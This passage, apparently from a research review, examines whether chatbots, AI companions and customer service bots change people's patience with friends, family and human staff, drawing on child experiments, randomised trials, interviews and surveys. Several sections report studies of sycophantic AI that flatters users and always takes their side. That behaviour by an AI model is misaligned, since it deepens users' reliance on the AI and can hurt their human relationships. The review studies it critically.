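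The researchers recruited 22 children aged 5 to 10. Each child used a tablet to chat with an animated character that a researcher secretly controlled. The character explained that it sometimes talked very slowly and that the child could say "bungo" to speed it up. Its speech then occasionally slowed to a fifth of normal speed. All the children learned to use the word, 14 of them without a reminder.

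Each child then talked to a second character, a parent, and a researcher they hadn't met. All three slowed down in the same way without mentioning the word. Parents tried it again at home.

| Who slowed down | Children who said "bungo" | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Second character | 17 of 22 | 77% |
| Parent, in the lab | 13 of 19 | 68% |
| Parent, at home | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| Unfamiliar researcher | 4 of 22 | 18% |

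The children carried the habit of saying "bungo" over to their parents almost as readily as to another machine. They said it matter-of-factly to the characters, but 11 of the 13 who said it to a parent in the lab did so playfully. Several parents called it an inside joke. Two children did get frustrated. When one child's mother kept talking slowly, the child looked into the camera and asked, "Can someone help her?"

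When the researcher asked questions very slowly, most children waited for the end of each one before answering. They may have been less patient than they looked, since some smirked, raised their eyebrows or exchanged glances with a parent. The study measured what the children did, so those who waited politely may still have thought the researcher should hurry up.

If adults behave similarly, habits from AI would show up first with family and close friends, where people feel least need to be polite. But the evidence comes from one session with only 22 children, so the true rate of saying "bungo" to a stranger could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 40%. The researcher also always came last and slowed down for only three questions, so the children had fewer chances to use the word. And no child learned it from a person, so the study can't show whether learning it from a machine made any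 difference.

Adults who are curt with digital assistants don't seem to become curt with people as a result. Burton and Gaskin (2019), in *Thank You, Siri*, surveyed and observed 274 people to measure their politeness to digital assistants and in general. The researchers had expected rudeness to carry over but found little reason to worry that it did, according to their university's announcement, *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?* (BYU, 2019). This is the clearest case of a habit with technology not carrying over to people, although the study was about manners rather than patience.

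### How chatbots differ

None of these researchers measured how long the same people would wait for a human helper before and after they got a faster technology. Experiments that vary the speed of a chatbot's replies also can't show whether people become less patient with human helpers if they measure only patience with the chatbot.

Even good evidence that older technologies didn't affect people's patience with each other would be only mildly reassuring about AI. Unlike a video player or a calculator, a chatbot gives advice and comfort, as a friend does.

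Burton and Gaskin thought the habit didn't spread because adults didn't see the assistants of 2019 as human enough. They expected stronger effects in children and from more humanlike devices. Today's chatbots are more humanlike in at least one respect, because they hold long conversations about personal problems.

Email and messaging are a less worrying precedent for chatbots than they seem. They let people reply faster, so anyone who came to expect quick replies had some evidence that people could give them. A chatbot's speed is not evidence of how quickly a person can reply, so if the student came to expect faster replies from her teacher, she would be applying a standard she has never seen a teacher meet.

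That could change if human helpers use AI themselves. A teacher who drafts replies with a chatbot may answer in ten minutes instead of half a day, and her students may then expect the same from her colleagues. Expected reply times would shorten, much as they may have done with email, even if no student compared a teacher with a machine.

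## Do friends and partners seem less satisfying after confiding in AI?

Confiding in an AI that always takes the user's side seems to make other people slightly less satisfying. Ibrahim and colleagues found this in a three-week experiment, the most direct test so far of whether AI changes how people feel about their friends and family. But they compared a flattering AI with an impartial one. Two other trials, which measured loneliness and social life more broadly, found no overall effect. Some heavy users say they have lost patience with their friends, while others say they have become calmer and more confident with people.

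### What people want from friends and get from AI

The three-week experiment was one of five preregistered studies, which together had 3,075 participants and 12,766 conversations with AI. In the first, 228 US adults described a personal situation they wanted advice on. Some then rated how important various kinds of support would be from someone close to them, and the rest rated the same kinds of support from an AI. People wanted much more emotional support, meaning understanding and care, from a person than from an AI (d = 0.77). They also wanted more esteem support, meaning recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64). The two groups did not clearly differ on practical advice.

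In the second study, 391 people talked their situation through with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI, then rated its support. The sycophantic AI scored higher on emotional support (d = 0.54) and esteem support (d = 0.73), which people usually prefer to get from a friend, but no higher on practical advice.

People who go to an AI for information may also get emotional support they didn't seek. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to leave her job, and it also tells her that she is brave and that anyone would feel as she does. She would normally have gone to a friend for that reassurance. Neither study shows that the AI was as supportive as a friend, though, because nobody in the second study rated a friend's support.

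### After one conversation

In the third study, 592 people each named someone they would normally ask for advice about their situation, such as a friend, partner or relative. They discussed the situation with a sycophantic or neutral AI, then said how they expected a conversation with that person to go. Those who had used the sycophantic AI expected to need slightly more effort to make the person understand them (d = 0.18) and felt slightly more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (d = 0.26).

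The expected effort is a prediction about a conversation that hadn't happened, not a judgment of how much effort it should take. Someone who expected hard work might even be pleasantly surprised if the friend was as understanding as ever. But the prediction could still do harm by discouraging people from having the conversation at all.

People can also feel they have talked enough without changing their standards for friends and partners or thinking less of them. The neutral AI may account for part of the difference, since its several perspectives could have left people with more to discuss.

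Both effects were somewhat larger when the person was a friend or relative than when it was a romantic partner. How close participants felt to the person made no clear difference, so closeness alone probably doesn't explain why the effects were smaller for partners.

### Three weeks of conversations

The fourth study followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI that questioned their views, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it, on topics they picked from a list of 16. The list centered on actions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, because an AI that agrees with everything is most likely to do damage in these cases.

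Participants with the sycophantic AI became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask their friends and family. The gap between these two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19). This difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. A mediation analysis linked it to how well the AI seemed to understand participants and how helpful they found it, but not to greater certainty about what to do.

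The sycophantic group also reported less satisfaction with its social interactions (5.51 against 5.70). Yet they didn't feel clearly less understood by other people than the neutral group did (d = −0.08). The main difference was in how well they felt the AI understood them. That feeling grew over the three weeks, even though the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations.

This is roughly what we would expect if AI raises the comparison level. Both groups found their friends and family about equally understanding, but people who had a more understanding AI to compare them with were less satisfied. Ibrahim and colleagues favour this kind of explanation.

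### Did people's standards really rise?

It isn't certain that anyone's satisfaction fell. Ibrahim and colleagues asked about satisfaction in surveys during the three weeks, but the group without AI took surveys only at the start and end. The paper compares the sycophantic group's satisfaction only with the neutral group's, which could be unusually high, because an impartial AI that explains how a quarrel looks from the other side might help people get on better with their families. The table shows how much the conclusion depends on the missing score for the group without AI.

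| If people with no AI would have scored | Effect of sycophantic AI | Effect of neutral AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5.70 | Lowers satisfaction by 0.19 | None |
| 5.60 | Lowers it by 0.09 | Raises it by 0.10 |
| 5.51 | None | Raises it by 0.19 |

Using an AI that never tires could also have made friends less satisfying for people in both AI groups, and comparing those groups with each other would not reveal this. The researchers do report one comparison with the no-AI group, in which AI users had slightly better emotional well-being, but they call that result only suggestive.

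Chatbots tend to flatter by default, so the researchers ran each of the neutral AI's answers through a second step that removed any affirming language. An ordinary chatbot probably falls between the neutral AI and the affirming one, so its effect on satisfaction, compared with the neutral AI, would probably be smaller than 0.19 points.

Another possibility is that participants' social lives actually got worse. The sycophantic AI gave more self-focused advice than the other AIs, and its users reported stronger intentions to act on the advice they got. If it tells a man that he is right to refuse his brother a loan, and he refuses, he may have an unpleasant week with his family even though he expects no more of his brother than before.

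Some evidence supports this. In experiments on real conflicts, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) found that sycophantic AI made people surer they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Users in the additional experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues did not blame the other person more, but that doesn't rule this out. The experiment involved a single conversation, and someone can refuse to make up without blaming the other person more.

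The mediation analysis is also weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers used it to link 41% of the fall in satisfaction to the narrower gap between how well people felt understood by other people and how well they felt understood by the AI. People who feel well understood by their friends will usually enjoy their friends' company more, so a wide gap will tend to go with high satisfaction regardless of how people feel about the AI. The sycophantic AI narrowed the gap mainly by seeming more understanding. A standard mediation analysis multiplies the AI's effect on the gap by the gap's association with satisfaction, so it could link part of the fall to the gap even if people's feelings about the AI had no influence on their feelings about their friends.

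When the researchers tested feeling understood by the AI on its own, it did not explain the fall. They conclude that the fall depends on how understood someone feels by the AI compared with the people in their life. But it may depend only on how understood they feel by those people. Entering the two measures into the analysis separately would help to distinguish these explanations.

Finally, satisfaction was an exploratory measure. Of the four primary outcomes, sycophantic AI clearly changed only one, the preference for AI advice. It had no clear effect on how well participants felt other people understood them, how open they were to being wrong, or how favourably they rated themselves compared with others. The researchers corrected for multiple comparisons between groups, but measuring many outcomes makes it more likely that one will differ by luck. A second trial with satisfaction as its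 main outcome and a no-AI group that answers the same questions would be much more convincing.

The researchers also checked who was most affected. Social ties made no clear difference to the primary outcomes. Satisfaction was not one of those outcomes, so it is still untested whether AI raises standards most for people with few other helpers.

### Which AI people choose

Sycophantic AI matters more if people prefer to use it. In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three AIs, without labels, and chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. The people who chose it were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

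People who can choose may therefore end up using the kind of AI whose users were less satisfied with their social lives. However, participants had only three exchanges with each AI before choosing, and their first impressions may not last.

### Warm chatbots lose some of their appeal

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how such impressions change. They had 2,026 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, by directly adjusting the model's internal activity. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and showed interest in being close to the user. After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point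 scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to 4 points.

Participants' ratings of how well the chatbot understood them also fell by 1.7 points a week, whereas participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial felt more understood. One possible reason is that Kirk and colleagues varied warmth, while Ibrahim and colleagues varied agreement, and the effect of agreement may fade more slowly. Another is that many of the UK participants discussed politics rather than their own lives. If an AI raises people's standards by seeming to understand them, it should raise those standards less as it comes to seem less understanding.

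Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on loneliness and social connection into one measure of social health, but didn't ask how satisfied people were with their social interactions. After a month, people with warm versions scored 0.05 standard deviations better than people with cold ones (95% confidence interval: 0.04 worse to 0.13 better). Warmth therefore probably did little harm to people's social lives, at least over that period. This is compatible with the finding on satisfaction, since someone can have as many friends as ever and be no lonelier, but enjoy their company slightly less.

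Participants did become attached to the chatbot. They felt sadder about ending conversations as the month went on, and at the end 44% chose to say goodbye to it even though this took extra time, compared with 28% in a parallel study where people talked to it only once. About 23% of participants in the month-long trial came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Attachment to an AI can therefore grow without any measurable change in how lonely or connected people are.

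### Replika or word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The satisfaction result lacks this kind of comparison. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not clearly differ in loneliness or social health. The social health questionnaire covered, among other things, how pleased people were with what they did with others, which is close to what Ibrahim and colleagues measured.

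However, the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. With about 78 people in each group, it had about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.20. It could easily have missed a fall in satisfaction as large as the one in the three-week advice trial.

For a while, the Replika users wanted company more than the word game players did. After one week, they averaged 1.95 out of 5 on a scale with items such as "I want or need someone to talk to right now", compared with 1.46 for the players. The gap was similar after two weeks but had disappeared by the end of the study. If chatting with any AI left people feeling they had talked enough, the Replika users would be expected to want company less than the players did.

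The Replika users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more, and mostly for the better. On day 21, the correlation between seeing Replika as humanlike and reporting a positive effect was 0.71, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one. It is hard to know how much weight to give this result, because Guingrich and Graziano found no link between seeing the chatbot as humanlike and scores on the social health questionnaire. Some word game players also attributed humanlike qualities to their games, and those who did so more tended to report larger effects on their relationships. Word games probably have little effect on relationships, so some people may simply give higher ratings to everything.

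The trials also involved much less chatting than some people do. The Replika trial involved ten minutes a day for 21 days, or three and a half hours in total. That is about a week's use for the people Manoli and colleagues recruited, who all used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week.

### What Replika users write on Reddit

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period, using people's Reddit posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika community. The researchers identified Replika users by phrases such as "my Replika" and compared them with similar Reddit users who talked about other chatbots, talked about voice assistants, or didn't post about AI.

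The method compares the change among Replika users with the change among similar people who don't use it. If the share of posts that mention loneliness rose from 2% to 3% among users and from 2% to 2.2% among non-users, the estimated effect of Replika would be 0.8 percentage points, because 0.2 points of the rise would have happened anyway. In the actual data, Replika users began to write more about relationships and grief, but their language also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

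Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, goes further in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, where she argues that an AI companion's unfailing support "quietly raises the perceived cost of human relationships", and that "over time, people stop reaching out". This closely matches the worry about tolerance. However, the posts are evidence of distress, and don't measure how much effort people feel their friendships take or how long they are willing to wait for a reply.

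It is also hard to be sure that Replika caused the distress. Yuan and colleagues interviewed 18 users of AI companions, who often said they had turned to AI during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. A man whose wife has just left him may download Replika and start writing about loneliness in the same month. Matching him with a man who wrote similar posts the year before won't help much if that man is still married. Some interviewees also benefited from practising difficult conversations with the AI before having them with, for example, a supervisor at work.

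Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria tried to isolate the effect of a chatbot's emotional skill in two experiments, which asked 167 and 350 university students to imagine using a chatbot (reported in Petrova, 2026, *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*). Students who read about a more emotionally intelligent chatbot reported better psychological well-being but less desire to socialise offline. Because they only imagined using the chatbot, their answers may reflect their beliefs about how such chatbots affect them, and those beliefs could be wrong.

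### Partners, friends and a dog

*The AI Amplifier Effect* draws on 62 hours of interviews with 30 people from a Chinese-language community who had romantic relationships with AI. Eight of them said that relying on AI had made them less motivated to spend time with friends and family. They saw real people as less accessible because friends and relatives can't always respond immediately. This is some of the only evidence on constant availability, which none of the trials isolated. It suggests that at least a few people compare their friends' response times with a machine's.

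One woman described almost exactly what critics of AI companions fear, saying she had become more selfish and that "if someone disagrees with me, I immediately become upset". When her friends didn't satisfy her, she used AI as a substitute. Her therapist had first suggested chatting with AI to relieve her feelings, but later advised her not to rely on it so much. She said her partner, friends and therapist had all noticed that she had changed for the worse.

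She had also used AI to simulate interactions with her dog. She then spent less time with the real one and grew more conscious of having to clean up after it. She said that she would like to abandon the dog but that her partner stopped her. If her account is right, her intolerance had spread to an animal she didn't rely on for replies. That looks more like a loss of practice at putting up with others than a higher standard for advice.

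However, the paper's clearest examples of lower tolerance all come from this one woman. She already had a therapist when she started using AI for support, and nobody can know how she would have treated her friends without the AI. Another participant called her AI partner her soulmate and her husband "the daily necessity", but she didn't say she had become less patient with him.

Other people in the same study reported the opposite. One said her relationship with her real partner improved after the AI relieved her stress. Another, who used to get irritable when people complained at work, said talking to her AI had taught her to stay calm and empathetic. She may have been imitating the AI's patience, or she may have been happier, since she had come to the AI after a relationship with a violent man. A third said AI had helped her learn "to manage my expectations in relationships".

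The researchers argue that these differences arise because AI amplifies whatever emotional state a user brings to it, so people who are avoiding others withdraw further and people who are recovering gain confidence. This is plausible, but it can too easily be made to fit any result, because one can decide what a user brought to the AI after seeing how things turned out. A fair test would measure people's habits before they started using AI and predict from them who would become less tolerant.

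Manoli and colleagues also heard from people whose lives had changed in both directions. One man stopped looking for human dates as soon as he started using Replika. He said human partners always have drawbacks, such as emotional baggage or "a pet I'm allergic to". He chose an alternative he preferred, which is different from becoming more critical of a partner he already had. He also believed romance was no longer realistic for him after a divorce and with a child to raise, so Replika may not have replaced a human partner.

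A woman in the same study had spent years going out as little as possible because of a visible disability. She and her Replika wrote a plan for her to text it if she needed help, and she began going out more. Another woman said Replika had eased her anxiety around people. Nearly all the Replika users interviewed said they would still prefer human relationships when circumstances allowed.

*The Arc of Artificial Romance* describes a more gradual risk. Some participants said they could focus almost entirely on their own needs with an AI partner, and some had begun to spend less time with friends. The researchers infer that, over time, the give and take of human relationships may come to feel like a burden. The participants themselves thought their AI relationships were good for their mental health.

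Interviews like these can show that some people notice a change and what they think caused it, but not how common it is, because the researchers recruited people who were already deeply involved with AI. Posts give a rough idea of what users choose to mention. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI companions. Only 1.1% explicitly reported replacing human relationships with AI, while 9.5% described emotional dependency or addiction, and 71% mentioned no harm. But people don't usually list harms when they post about something they love. Someone who has become less patient may also be the last to notice, so it would help to interview their friends.

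### Teenagers

Teenagers are still learning how to be friends with people, so AI could affect their expectations more than adults'. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports an April and May 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of media. Of these teenagers, 72% had tried an AI companion, defined broadly enough to include ChatGPT when used for personal conversation.

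Of the teenagers surveyed, 67% found conversations with AI companions less satisfying than conversations with real-life friends. Another 21% found them about equally satisfying, and 10% preferred the AI conversations. These figures include the 28% who had never used an AI companion and so were guessing. If all of these non-users said AI was less satisfying, about 43% of those who had used it found it at least as satisfying as talking to friends. The true figure may be lower, since some non-users may have guessed in AI's favour.

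Robb and Mann found that 80% of teenagers who used AI companions spent more time with friends than with AI, and only 6% spent more time with AI. A third had at some point chosen to discuss something important with AI instead of a person. Some users said they used AI companions because they were always available (17%) or didn't judge them (14%), but entertainment and curiosity were more common reasons.

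Among users, 39% said they had applied social skills they practised with AI in real life, most often starting conversations. Girls were more likely to say this than boys (45% compared with 34%). The survey didn't measure whether the people these users talked to noticed any improvement.

A single survey also can't show whether teenagers' standards have changed, because nobody asked the same teenagers to rate their friends before they used AI. A girl who finds a chatbot as satisfying as her friends may still like her friends as much as she did before she used it.

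## Do customers become less patient with human staff?

Customers who have just struggled with a bad chatbot seem to be harder on the person who takes over. There is much less evidence that good AI service makes customers expect more of human staff. In some situations, they choose to wait for a person or dislike a very fast reply. Emotionally skilled AI may also make employees seem slightly less human, which could affect how customers treat them even if customers' standards stay the same.

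### Do employees seem less human?

In five preregistered online experiments, Kim and McGill found that people see other human beings as less human when an AI seems emotionally capable. Participants watched or read about a machine but didn't talk to one. In each experiment, some were shown a machine that seemed to have or understand emotions, and the others were shown one that didn't.

In the first experiment, 195 people watched a video of Atlas, a two-legged robot. Some saw it dance and others saw it do parkour, but all read the same description of it as a search and rescue robot. In what looked like a separate survey, they then rated three ways of treating workers: replacing factory meals with shakes, housing staff in tiny capsule rooms, and using wristbands to track warehouse workers' every movement. People who saw the robot dance were more supportive, although both groups' averages were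 below the midpoint of the scale.

The next two experiments asked participants how human they thought people in general were, for example whether a person would be "mechanical and cold, like a robot". The last two gave participants a choice with a small real stake. In one, they read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and then chose between an Amazon and a Costco gift card, to be received if they won a draw. In the other, they could donate a 25-cent bonus to a fund for the mental health of customer service staff.

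| People | More emotional machine | Less emotional machine | Outcome | Result (more against less emotional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | Dancing robot | Robot doing parkour | Support for harsh treatment of workers, out of 7 | 3.04 against 2.64 (d = 0.38) |
| 451 | Dancing robot, ordinary abilities | Robot doing parkour, ordinary abilities | Seeing people as less human, out of 7 | 3.32 against 2.99 (d = 0.32) |
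| Same 451 | Dancing robot, superhuman vision | Robot doing parkour, superhuman vision | Seeing people as less human, out of 7 | 2.83 against 3.16 (d = −0.37) |
| 651 | Therapy program | Survey analysis program | Seeing people as less human, out of 7 | 3.12 against 2.86 (d = 0.21) |
| 280 | Article on AI that understands emotions | Article on AI that doesn't | Chose the Amazon card | 65% against 52% |
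| 331 | Assistant that adapts to customers' feelings | Assistant that summarises customers' details | Donated the bonus | 37% against 50% |

Participants saw other people as more human, rather than less, when they read that the robot could also see in infrared, ultraviolet and X-ray. Kim and McGill argue that such a robot is too unlike a person to be grouped with people, so people seem more human by contrast. The tendency to see others as less human disappeared when the AI was intelligent but not emotional. Participants who read about a medical diagnosis program scored 2.92 on the scale measuring this tendency, and those who read about the survey program scored 2.86, which is not a clear difference.

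It is hard to say which of these results applies to a customer service chatbot. The chatbot may sound sympathetic, as the therapy program did, but it also answers in seconds at any hour, which no person can do. Staff should seem less human if customers notice the sympathy more, but they may seem more human, though slow, if customers mainly notice the speed.

The gift card and donation results may also have little to do with how human people seem. Kim and McGill propose that the emotionally capable AI seemed more human, that people therefore seemed less human, and that participants then cared less about Amazon's workers. They analysed both results with logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds of a choice. Reading about emotionally capable AI raised the log-odds of choosing the Amazon card by 0.51, but the proposed chain accounted for only about 0.04 of that, or roughly 1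 of the 13 percentage points. In the donation experiment, it accounted for 0.03 out of 0.54.

Most of the difference therefore probably has other causes. An enthusiastic article about AI might make people think better of a technology company. Participants may also have assumed that if an assistant can handle customers' emotions, the staff were under less stress and needed the fund less.

Seeing staff as less human is also different from expecting more of them. Kim and McGill suggest that companies that are used to AI could come to expect employees to work longer hours with fewer breaks, but they didn't test this. Their closest test measured support for the tracking wristband, which was meant to make workers more efficient. Support averaged 2.97 among people who had seen the robot dance and 2.58 among the others, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

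The experiments support a more modest claim than Kim's warning that AI "can quietly reshape how we see and treat one another", which appears in LSE's announcement of the research, *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*. Participants never dealt with an employee, and each experiment took place within a single survey, so the results don't show whether the effect lasts until a customer next phones a helpline.

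### When staff have AI help

Two large field studies looked at real customers, though in both the AI helped the staff. Zhang and Narayandas, who studied the moods of agents at an American meal delivery company, also ran an experiment on the company's customers. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* summarises the results, which cover 138 agents and more than 250,000 chats. The company gave agents a tool that read customers' messages and suggested replies, and chose at random when each agent got it. Customers didn't know about the tool.

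The researchers used a two-way fixed effects model, which in simplified form is

outcome = δ × (1 if the agent has AI, otherwise 0) + agent effect + day effect + other factors.

The agent effect accounts for some agents always being faster than others, and the day effect accounts for some days being busier. The remaining term, δ, is the estimated effect of AI. It was −0.250 for the logarithm of response time, according to the *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*. Since e to the power of −0.250 is about 0.78, agents with AI took about 22% less time to reply.

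Customers' last messages were also more positive, after allowing for how positive their first ones were. The estimated improvement (δ) was 0.451, on a scale with a maximum of 2. This kind of model can give misleading estimates when agents start using a tool at different times, so the researchers also tried two other methods, which gave 0.42 and 0.28. All three methods found an improvement, but its size is less certain than the first estimate suggests.

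Speed was probably not the main reason customers were happier. The researchers rated how much empathy, information and practical help the agents' messages contained in 162,419 chats. For the most general category of enquiry, taking these ratings into account reduced the estimated effect of AI on customers' mood from 0.321 to 0.106. This separates the effects of speed and quality only roughly, because the tool made replies faster and better at the same time.

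Customers with repeat complaints got faster replies too, but their mood barely improved. One kept receiving the wrong deliveries after the company opened a new warehouse. When the agent offered credit, the customer said this was "not a solution" and asked how the company planned to fix the problem.

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 support agents at a large business software company as it introduced a similar tool in stages. Agents with AI resolved 15% more issues an hour. Customers wrote to them more politely and were less likely to ask for a manager. Brynjolfsson and colleagues interpret the drop in requests for a manager as a sign that customers questioned the agents' competence less often.

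These two studies are good evidence that AI can make human helpers' work more pleasant by making them better at helping. But neither study checked how the same customers later treated staff who didn't have AI, so they don't show what customers expect. Those customers may have come to expect equally quick replies from everyone, like the students whose teacher drafts replies with a chatbot.

### After a chatbot fails

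Many companies make customers talk to a chatbot before they can reach a person. At the meal delivery company, when the chatbot had failed and a human agent then replied very quickly, customers suspected they were talking to another bot. Slower replies improved customers' mood and helped to rebuild their trust, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute.

These customers found the person too much like the chatbot, and they applied their low opinion of it to someone who was in fact doing better. People who worry about AI would expect them to find the person too slow instead. In the theory's terms, this result is closer to assimilation than to contrast.

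Agents were about 2 percentage points less likely to use the AI's suggestions word for word when the customer had just dealt with a chatbot that didn't understand them. They may have guessed that such customers would be suspicious of machine-written text, or the chatbot's failure may have made the agents trust their own AI tool less.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on the same kind of handover at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. The AI handled customer chats by itself, and a person took over some of them. Customers' ratings of the service depended on why the person had stepped in.

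When a person took over because the AI couldn't handle the enquiry, customers gave about the same ratings as when a person handled the whole chat, and they were no more likely to contact the company again. When a person took over because software had detected frustration, ratings were 0.93 points lower and the share of customers who contacted the company again was 6 percentage points higher. When staff decided for themselves to step in, ratings were 0.52 points lower, but the share who contacted the company again was, if anything, 3 percentage points lower.

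Customers in the first case went from an AI to a person and were as satisfied as if they had never used the AI. If a few minutes with a tireless machine made people harder to please, their ratings should have fallen too. But standards that rise over months of good AI service wouldn't show up in a single chat, and an AI that has just failed to answer a question may not raise anyone's standards.

The lower ratings after frustration look more like the result of a bad mood that the human helper couldn't fix. Customers may also have been marking down the AI, if they were rating the whole chat. And frustrated customers may have had worse problems from the start, which would have lowered their ratings whoever helped them.

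A little slowness may help in such cases. *Human-like AI not always the answer in customer service* (Septianto, 2026) describes research in which customers with a service problem felt more relieved after using a text chatbot than after using a voice bot. Septianto suggests that typing takes longer than speaking and gives people time to calm down. The study compared two machines, so it doesn't show that customers would welcome slower human staff. Still, this study and the meal delivery experiment are evidence against the idea that customers always prefer a faster answer.

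### Choosing to wait for a person

People often prefer to wait for a person even when a chatbot is available immediately. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) first asked 400 people about a recent customer service experience.

| | Chatbot | Live agent |
|---|---|---|
| Waited less than a minute | 77–79% | 24–33% |
| Request resolved | 34–42% | 79–87% |
| Average satisfaction, out of 5 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

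The ranges reflect the survey's two waves. The chatbots were much quicker to reach but failed more often than not, and people were less satisfied with them. If customers average such experiences into the standard they set for staff, they should become less patient with queues but more forgiving of a person who can't solve the problem. Chatbots have improved since, so this prediction may already be out of date for companies with the best ones.

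Kagan and colleagues then ran experiments in which participants had to sit through real waits before collecting a payment. They could wait for a live agent who was certain to resolve their request, or start immediately with a chatbot that might fail and send them to a queue.

Suppose a customer can either wait 8 minutes for an agent or try a chatbot. The chatbot takes 1 minute and succeeds half the time, and if it fails, the customer waits another 10 minutes. The chatbot takes 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 minutes on average, so someone who only wanted to save time would choose it. In choices like this, participants picked the chatbot much less often than people minimising their expected wait would have.

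Kagan and colleagues call this gatekeeper aversion, a reluctance to start with a helper who may have to pass you on to someone else. It combines a dislike of not knowing how long you will wait with a dislike of being transferred. Both appeared even when the researchers removed all mention of humans and bots and offered two unnamed channels, so most of the reluctance did not come from preferring people.

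When the waits were long, participants avoided the chatbot more if they knew it was a chatbot. In a later experiment, where research assistants played the live agents over a real chat tool, participants were slightly more reluctant to use the bot. More people chose the chatbot when they were shown the average total wait for each option, so some had probably misjudged which was faster.

These experiments show that instant service hasn't made people unwilling to queue for a person, at least when that person is more reliable. But the experiments measured which option people chose, and someone who chooses to wait may still resent the wait.

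### Staff can get used to AI too

The clearest sign of a shifted reference point in customer service comes from the staff. In their study of agents' moods, Zhang and Narayandas asked agents at the end of each working day how happy they were, from −3 (very unhappy) to 3 (very happy), and whether they had worked on chat, which had the AI tool, or on email or phone, which did not.

The researchers regressed each day's mood on whether the agent had been given AI, controlling for experience, channel and week. In this first analysis, AI seemed to make agents less happy (coefficient −0.381). The researchers then separated agents who only ever worked on chat from those who also answered emails or phone calls.

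The coefficient was +2.079 for agents who only worked on chat and 3.196 lower, or −1.117, for the others. If the model is linear, as the published equation implies, AI raised the mood of the chat-only agents by about two steps on the scale and lowered the mood of the others by about one. The researchers found no clear difference between the two groups on chat days, so the drop in mood came from the days when agents went back to working without AI.

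Zhang and Narayandas's interviews with agents supported the idea that the agents' reference point had shifted. The company randomized when agents got AI but not which agents worked on several channels, so those agents may have differed from the rest in other ways. Agents may also have resented having a useful tool on some days and not on others.

The agents were judging their own work without a tool, not the work of a human helper. A customer would show a similar effect if her bank resolved everything in seconds with AI and she then felt worse than she used to about waiting for a person at her phone company. None of the customer studies looked for this.

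### What customers say about their own patience

Companies that sell customer service software often publish surveys about impatience. They have a financial interest in the results, because a company that thinks its customers are losing patience is more likely to buy software to speed up its service.

One such survey was by Twilio, which sells software for communicating with customers. *Australian consumers losing patience with AI* (Gupta, 2026) reports that 53% of the Australians surveyed said they were patient with AI chatbots and 54% with automated voice menus, compared with 88% with a person on live chat and 90% with a person on the phone. Half said the use of AI in customer service was making them less patient.

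That last figure doesn't directly support the worry, because it doesn't show whom people have become less patient with. Far more of them said they were patient with people than with chatbots, so many may have meant only that chatbots annoy them. Septianto cites another survey, of 1,031 Australians, in which 78% had used automated customer service and only 39% were satisfied with it. People who deal with bad automated service could lose patience without expecting any more of human staff.

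The 88% and 90% aren't entirely reassuring either. In the Twilio survey, 96% believed that customers are expected to be patient and polite, so some may have given the answer that made them look good. There is also no earlier figure to compare these with, so they can't show whether customers have become less patient with people since chatbots arrived.

The *2025 State of AI in CX Holiday Report* from Forethought, which sells AI customer service agents, reports that 57% of US adults wouldn't wait more than 10 minutes for service, up from 50% in 2024 (Thomas, 2025). The share who become frustrated after 5 minutes rose from 14% to 20%. The share who felt that waits had got longer rose only from 43% to 47%, so Thomas concludes that customers have become less patient, not that service has become much slower.

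The year-on-year comparison is shaky. The report's note on methods says such comparisons use two surveys but dates both to September and October 2025, so it is unclear where the 2024 figures come from. Each survey has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If the 2024 figures are about as precise, the margin for a change between years is nearly 6 points, and the rises of 7 and 6 points only just exceed it.

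Even if the rise is real, AI may not be the cause. Prices, staff cuts or a bad year for deliveries could also make people less willing to wait. The survey did find that 42% thought AI had made customer service less helpful, up from 31%, and that people's main complaint was automated systems that wouldn't connect them to a person. Some customers who refuse to wait 10 minutes may already have spent that long trying to get past a bot.

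### Following the same customers

None of these studies followed the same customers from before they had AI service until they were used to it. The Alibaba experiment comes closest, but it can only show what happens within a chat. The Forethought survey covers a longer period, but it compares different people.

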